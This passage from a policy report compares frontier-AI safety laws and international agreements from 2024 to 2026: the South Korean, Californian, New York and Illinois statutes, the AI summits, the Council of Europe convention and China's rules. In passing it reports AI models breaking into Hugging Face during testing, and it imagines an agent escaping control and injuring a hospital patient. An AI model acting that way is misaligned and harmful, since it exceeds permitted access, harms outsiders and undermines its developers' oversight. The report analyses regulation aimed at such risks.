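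The wording gives this argument some support. The Seoul text calls for thresholds that companies may define by model capabilities, and it should be possible to assess whether those thresholds have been breached. The EU's Code of Practice asks for measurable risk tiers that developers define by model capabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers thresholds, and two other states have since made frameworks compulsory. Stelling and colleagues also treat the frameworks as a source for legislation. This doesn't prove that legislators copied the Seoul text, because Anthropic's policy was already eight months old when the summit met, and legislators may have learned from the companies directly.

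Copying also has a drawback. Under SB 53 a company can be fined for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, so the law gives companies a reason to put less in the frameworks it requires. The evidence so far is mixed. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but in the same months several of them loosened their pledges to pause.

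### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act covers "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, the labelling of generative AI, and the safety of "high-performance" AI. Only the rules on high-performance AI concern the most capable models.

They apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. This threshold is ten times the EU's and about the level President Biden chose. Operators of these systems may have to run a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report on how they do so. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* places these duties in Article 32 and notes that if a system is both high-performance and high-impact, its operator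 owes both sets of duties. The companies' commitments likewise call for risk assessment across a model's life, but Cooley's account of the Act mentions no duty to hold back a model whose risks remain too high.

The Act's penalties for these breaches are mild, and none are criminal. The government first issues a corrective order, and only a company that ignores it can be fined, up to 30 million won (about $20,300), according to a news report relayed by Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about fifty times as high. The government says it deliberately kept the fines low because it wants companies to comply and does not aim to punish them. Min is more critical of this design in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

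Even these fines are on hold until at least 22 January 2027. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the government will not carry out fact-finding investigations during that period either, and that officials may extend it. In December 2026 the Act binds companies, but the authorities have agreed not to check whether they comply. This puts it at the third of the five steps between a warning and an enforced duty, where the EU's rules for large models stood until August.

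It is also uncertain whether the safety duties cover any model. In May 2026 Epoch AI counted only three models in the world above 10^26 operations. Developers have probably trained others above that threshold since, but the size of a training run does not determine which company owes the duty when one firm builds a model and another sells a service based on it. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* found that the Act gave little detail on this, and the government issued its decree and guidelines partly to fill the gap. But in November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, argued that it was still unclear who owed which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang also criticised the lack of adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible, and compensating victims, when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

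## 2024 to 2026: California, New York and Illinois write safety frameworks into law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to write safety frameworks, which companies had only promised to do in Seoul. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three are much less demanding than the bill that began the effort, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

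### SB 1047 and the fight over it

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with costly fine-tuned versions (existing models trained further). Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have prohibited such release or use if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

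SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to cut off the customer's computing power. President Biden's draft rule for cloud companies, from the same winter, covered only foreign customers. Experts told CSIS that even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

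If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a $100 million training run, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Its chief executive had asked for a federal licensing agency 15 months earlier. Eight members of Congress from California also urged a veto, which Pho calls an unusual intervention in a state bill.

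Much of the argument was about models whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall these models, and the bill required a shutdown only of copies the developer still controlled. But the duty to take reasonable care also covered harm that other people might do with a modified copy. Opponents expected this to deter companies from publishing the weights that universities and small firms depend on. Supporters could answer that these models most need testing before release because they cannot be recalled.

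### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote, in a passage quoted by CSIS, that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

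Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored where a model is used suits a hiring tool better than a model that can help design a pathogen, which is dangerous wherever someone uses it. His objection that the bill covered only the largest models is stronger, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it also misses small, dangerous models, and it reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of developers.

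### What SB 53 dropped and what it kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency. Wiener then expanded SB 53, basing it on the report's advice to "trust, but verify", as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047.

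| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
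| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Legislators made some of these cuts late. CSIS records that they added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies as a whistleblower. An engineer outside the safety team who finds that a colleague has hidden a test result may not qualify for the new protections, although California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of a legal violation.

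SB 53 is broader than its predecessor in one way. It names a model's escape from its developer's control as a separate danger, which CSIS says no earlier state bill did. Like SB 1047, it also reaches models that a company uses only internally. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer's framework must explain how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards;
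- uses outside evaluators;
- secures unreleased model weights;
- responds to critical incidents;
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting round the company's oversight.

The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. As under President Biden's order, the duty covers only assessments the developer has made. In Europe, companies can argue that the AI Act does not cover internal use at all until a model is on the market.

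Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The law does not penalize dangerous conduct as such, and it lets companies decide what to commit to in their frameworks. A company that loosens its commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026, still complies if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days.

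Defenders of the law see this as deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which regulating early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. This is a reasonable defence of a first statute if the evidence reaches the people who would write the next one.

### New York's RAISE Act

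New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The version New York's legislature passed was stricter than California's law. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

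Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) even copies California's legislative finding that the state leads the world in AI through companies large and small and remarkable universities, applying it to New York instead.

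New York changed California's approach by cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, leaving out whistleblower protection, and putting a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge of administering the law. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, and large developers fund it in proportionate shares. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, this funding provision was new to the bill and absent from California's law.

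From January, large developers must also register and hold a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Unlike the licence that Sam Altman proposed in 2023, registration under the Act does not depend on evidence that the model is safe. The register may be most useful as a public list of large frontier developers. California has no such list, so outsiders have to work out which companies its law covers.

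The office had little time to prepare. It announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). At the announcement, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. The office's power to add reporting rules probably does not cover such safeguards, so Hochul would need a new statute.

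### Illinois and the independent audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the Republican leaders of both chambers among the sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. The law follows the California model but also requires the yearly outside audit that California and New York had both removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between the three laws.

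From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated, and how well its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

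The Illinois audit requirement is the first provision in any of the three laws that has someone other than the developer routinely check what the developer writes. But the auditor checks compliance with the statute and the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. State officials may also see no more than the public does, because the Act lets the company redact the copy they request. Even so, a large developer will probably use the same framework in all three states, so an Illinois audit could also reveal breaches of the California and New York laws.

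Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, a year after its requirements for registration, incident reports and reports on new models begin. The delay will matter little, since the same companies already need a framework in California.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
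| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Developers with full duties | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
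| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can sue for fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Several secondary accounts give figures that differ from the current laws. A summary on JD Supra puts New York's fines at $10 million and $30 million, the amounts before the March amendments. CSIS lists Illinois's deadline for incident reports as 15 days, but the statute sets 72 hours. Capitol News Illinois puts the state's damage threshold at $1 million instead of the statutory $1 billion.

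### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue sells a frontier model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find that an agent running on the model has escaped their control and disrupted a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. Loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident under all three laws.

| Report due | Recipient | Required by |
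|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All three states |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | New York |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | Illinois |
| Tuesday 16 March | Office of Emergency Services | California |

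New York and Illinois count the reporting period from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, while California counts it from when the company discovers the incident. If the engineers have strong evidence on 1 March but confirm the cause only on 8 March, the company could argue that its California report is due on 23 March, 19 days after the other two. The hospital could be in Texas, because none of the laws requires the harm to occur in the state that receives the report.

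If the company tells nobody, each state can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report. The total of $3 million is 0.15% of the company's revenue. If the company had already broken the New York and Illinois laws, the maximum would be $7 million. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be $60 million for the same company.

The public might learn nothing from the reports themselves, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) criticises New York for this, but the laws' defenders reasonably argue that a report may describe a flaw others could exploit. Each state will publish anonymised totals instead. The March 2027 incident would probably appear in California's and New York's totals in January 2028 and in Illinois's a year later.

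If the agent had only copied the hospital's files and nobody had been hurt, the company would normally have nothing to report in any of the three states.

### Enforcement in California's first year

Something similar actually happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would have set a shorter reporting deadline and required an outside auditor, but whether either would have prevented the intrusion is speculation.

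OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026), but in August 2026 it asked for the statute to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026). The Carnegie report also urges California to strengthen its approach by ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthening independent evaluation, and preparing for AI that automates AI research, which SB 53 does not mention.

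In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, made the first prominent accusation of a breach. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute illustrates a problem with fining companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves, since a company can cite its own ambiguous wording as a defense.

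California's attorney general went further by suing OpenAI in November. The claim that the company misled the public is close to what SB 53 bans, which is making false statements about catastrophic risk. The claim that it tested models without adequate safeguards fits the statute only if OpenAI's framework promised those safeguards. California's older consumer protection laws also allow the attorney general to sue over misleading statements, so a state victory would not necessarily prove that SB 53 works.

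The public does not yet know how many incidents companies have reported, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. SB 53 is at the fourth step on the scale from warning to enforced duty, since its duties are binding and the attorney general can already sue over them. It will reach the fifth if the attorney general uses it against a developer for a breach. The New York and Illinois laws have been enacted but do not bind anyone until January.

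### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal law could override all three state statutes at once through pre-emption. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Congress was still debating this moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

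President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and outlined ways to withhold federal funds from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution, for instance because it burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak.

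Neither constitutional argument is sure to defeat the frontier laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected an interstate commerce challenge to California's pork rules, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The forced speech argument is more likely to succeed because the frontier laws mostly require companies to publish information, but governments have long required companies to disclose facts about dangerous products.

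In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law overriding state AI laws that the White House called cumbersome. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 followed. The Congressional Research Service describes it as setting out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. CSIS says the core elements of the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. The effect of pre-emption on catastrophic risk could therefore depend on what replaces the state laws. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal duties in their place, but a federal law with frameworks and testing could extend the state duties to the whole country and add to them.

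Supporters of federal pre-emption argue that an AI model is a national product. A developer cannot easily build one version for Illinois and another for Texas, so California legislators end up regulating companies with customers in other states, who never voted for those legislators. The administration adds that a patchwork of state laws raises costs and slows American companies in their race with China.

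The governors reply that they acted because Congress had not. At the signing in Chicago, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Hochul said her law and California's formed a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind, according to Government Technology. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

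The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for laws on frontier models. The three states' laws share their definitions and most of their duties almost word for word, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees them as an emerging de facto national standard. A developer still faces different deadlines, two registers and one audit, but this is a modest burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The complaint is stronger for the hundreds of other AI bills that states have introduced, on subjects such as hiring and chatbots.

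The states have also left room for a federal standard. California and New York may accept incident reports filed under an equivalent federal rule instead of their own. Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it also requires independent audits. California and Illinois have barred their cities from regulating frontier models, and the federal government wants to place a similar restriction on states.

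As of December 2026, no federal statute has displaced the three laws. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register.

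## 2025 to early 2026: later summits, international texts, and the choices of China and Japan

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris in February 2025 and dropped "safety" from the title, calling it the AI Action Summit. At the fourth, in New Delhi a year later, governments endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "harm". American and British officials continued to work on the possible use of AI in biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they mostly described this work as security.

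### Paris and the two refusals

US Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Near the end, he added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window".

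Vance's best argument was that established companies often demand regulation most loudly, so governments should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the company. Sam Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency invites that suspicion, but OpenAI, Google and Meta later opposed SB 1047. Vance left the warnings of 2023 mostly unanswered. He discussed jobs, censorship, energy and authoritarian states that steal technology, but not engineered pathogens or loss of control. He did promise to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten Americans, so he accepted that AI could be dangerous if adversaries had it.

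Fifty-eight countries, including China, Japan and India, signed the joint statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. Under "trust and safety", the signatories specifically promised to keep addressing only one risk, the risk to information integrity. The statement also covers energy use, jobs, market concentration and access for developing countries. It does not mention weapons, loss of control, or anything like the "catastrophic" harm that many of the same governments had acknowledged at Bletchley.

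The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for contrary reasons, as the Law Gazette observed. The US government gave no reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint exactly what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). In July a British minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the government's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

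The British complaint was accurate, since the Paris text doesn't mention national security, but it is harder to reconcile with what Britain did next.

### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does even less to address a government's national security concerns. The AI Impact Summit (2026) version lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" notes that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important and recognises the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". It also welcomes a shared collection of optional tools and benchmarks for countries. The text is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

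| Summit text | What it contains on catastrophic harm | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and control | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Severe risks from chemical and biological weapons and from models that evade oversight | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
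| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing specific; praise for the two earlier summits | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | 87 countries, the EU and one UN fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Governments may have removed the danger from the summit texts partly to collect signatures, especially the American one. But the hosts also invited far more countries, most of which do not build frontier models. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants hoped to stop the benefits of AI from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies. A government that cannot afford the chips to run a model has good reason to put access ahead of the risks of building one. However, no other regular meeting of leaders took over the subject that the Bletchley summit had been created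 to discuss.

The Paris and New Delhi texts, like the two earlier ones, do not bind any developer. So governments changed what they would jointly acknowledge, but they did not remove any legal duty.

### American dominance and the security passages

Three days after revoking President Biden's order, President Trump issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which commits the United States to sustaining and enhancing its "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It requires an action plan within 180 days and a review of agencies' work under Biden's order, but places no duty on developers.

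Even the administration has been unclear about which order revoked Biden's. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 order published in the Federal Register, Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and wrote that he had revoked it pursuant to Order 14179. The U.S. Code attributes the revocation to an earlier order, 14148.

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, opens with a race for global dominance but keeps several of the concerns of 2023. The Institute for Law & AI points to its passage on the "novel national security risks" that the most powerful systems may pose, and to its proposals for research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and control. Under the plan, a federal testing centre would evaluate frontier models for such risks in partnership with their developers,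 and agencies would recruit people who can do this work, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Like Biden's order, the plan would also tie federal research funding to the screening of synthetic DNA.

The security passages were recommendations to agencies, so a developer that declined to take part in an evaluation would have broken no law. The US government still recognised much of the danger in writing, but by dropping Biden's reporting duty it had given up its only compulsory source of information about that danger.

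The plan also helps explain the thin summit texts. The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* lists evaluating frontier models in the same chapter as countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. An administration that sees those bodies as a place to compete with China is unlikely to use them to agree limits on risk.

### Two safety institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The department called the change a "reset" in its press release (DSIT, 2025), and the government said the institute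 would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute followed in June and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Action Plan relies on for testing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the centre's tasks.

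The evidence suggests that the new names marked a retreat from the harms Kamala Harris had described in London, such as biased facial recognition, more than the retreat from catastrophic risk that many people saw in them. The Action Plan, for instance, tells the federal standards agency to delete references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Mass-casualty weapons remained a concern in both countries because they fit easily under national security.

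Loss of control fits less easily, since there may be no enemy, but the British government kept it. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Neither renaming changed the law, so the British institute still had no power to demand a model.

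### The Council of Europe's convention

One international treaty on AI is meant to be legally binding, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

The convention binds states, and through them it may reach companies. Under Article 3 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private firms, a party must "address" the risks either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do. Norway chose the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet the obligation through its AI Act, so the convention should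 add few new duties for developers in the EU. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova traces this treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the text.

The exceptions matter more for catastrophic risk:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, provided these respect international law and its own democratic institutions.
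- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exception a blanket exemption and criticises the convention's unclear scope. "Blanket" is a little strong given the proviso, but the state invoking the exception will normally also decide whether it applies. The research exception is narrower than the one in the EU's AI Act, which now looks useful. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and testing that might expose outsiders' private data could count as interfering with their rights and so fall outside the exception. This reading is untried, and a company could reasonably argue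 against it.

The convention doesn't mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control. A state could still have a duty to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic, because the parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights and an epidemic threatens the right to life. But the text sets no threshold, test or reporting deadline for frontier models.

The treaty is not in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so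 its ratification doesn't count towards the three. Even with four more ratifications the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027. The United States, Britain and Japan have signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed.

### A UN panel, and a sentence on nuclear weapons

Member states chose a panel of scientists from the models for a UN body on AI that António Guterres had suggested in 2023. The Paris signatories reaffirmed a commitment to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly set up both by resolution in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The resolution scheduled the dialogue, a meeting of governments and others, for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither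 body can inspect laboratories or demand documents, and their mandate excludes military AI.

That omission excludes nuclear command, on which the two largest AI powers had reached their own understanding. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not made that commitment with the United States before. The United States, Britain and France had made similar statements in 2022.

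The understanding is one sentence in the two governments' accounts of a meeting, with no treaty text, inspections or agreed meaning of "control". It covers only the final decision, so it would still be met if software detected an attack and recommended a strike, and a president had six minutes to approve it. Verification would also be very difficult, because no nuclear state will show a rival the software in its command system.

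Congress wrote something similar into law a month later. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that the president's decisions on nuclear weapons require "positive human actions" to carry out. This goes further than the Lima sentence, since it also mentions the validation of communications from commanders. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it covers only American forces. The principle also predates Lima, since the Pentagon had already adopted it in 2022.

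### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states do not need a new treaty, because they already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Experts disagree about the probability that AI will cause extinction, but generally accept that it is above zero.
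2. Under the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm.
3. The principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies beyond the environment and without a treaty on AI.
4. Human rights law obliges states to protect life, including against threats from private parties.
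5. States must therefore take regulatory action now to reduce the risk.

The second step is attractive because extinction is completely irreversible and nobody can gather evidence about how often it happens. The case for precaution is therefore at least as strong here as for any other harm.

The argument depends most on its third step, and Druzin and colleagues concede that the legal contours of the precautionary principle are still disputed. International courts have been cautious about it. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a river treaty, but did not declare a general rule. A year later, the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a trend towards making the approach part of customary law, which implies that it was not yet customary law. The International Court's 2025 opinion on climate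 change gives precaution a firmer place in states' duty to prevent environmental harm. This helps the argument somewhat, but the court had a large body of agreed climate science to draw on, and there is no equivalent for AI takeover.

Even if a court accepted all five steps, it would still have to decide what states must do. "Take regulatory action" could mean a ban, a licence, a reporting duty or a well-funded institute, and Rishi Sunak could have claimed in 2023 that Britain was already complying. Precaution can also be used against regulation. Vance would reply that slow progress against disease, or a Chinese lead in military AI, carries grave risks as well. Druzin and colleagues discuss costs and benefits, but there is no agreed method of weighing a small chance of extinction against them.

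The article also understates existing law. It describes Biden's order as limited to matters such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, but the order's reporting duty also covered biological weapons. It faults the EU's AI Act for not confronting extinction. The Act does not use that word, but it imposes duties concerning systemic risk and mentions loss of control in a recital. For now, the article's argument is more useful for persuading legislators to act than for suing states that have not acted.

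### China: licensing in all but name, for a different danger

China signed the Bletchley Declaration and probably has more experience than any other signatory in enforcing rules on generative AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, bind companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can order a company to correct violations or suspend its service. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

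In practice this is close to the licence that Altman requested from the US Senate, but it deals mainly with other dangers. A technical document from February 2024 that guides the assessments lists 31 risks in five groups, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample must be acceptable. A failure rate of one in ten may be tolerable for offensive text, but it would be useless as a standard for instructions on making a pathogen. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a model that escaped during internal testing.

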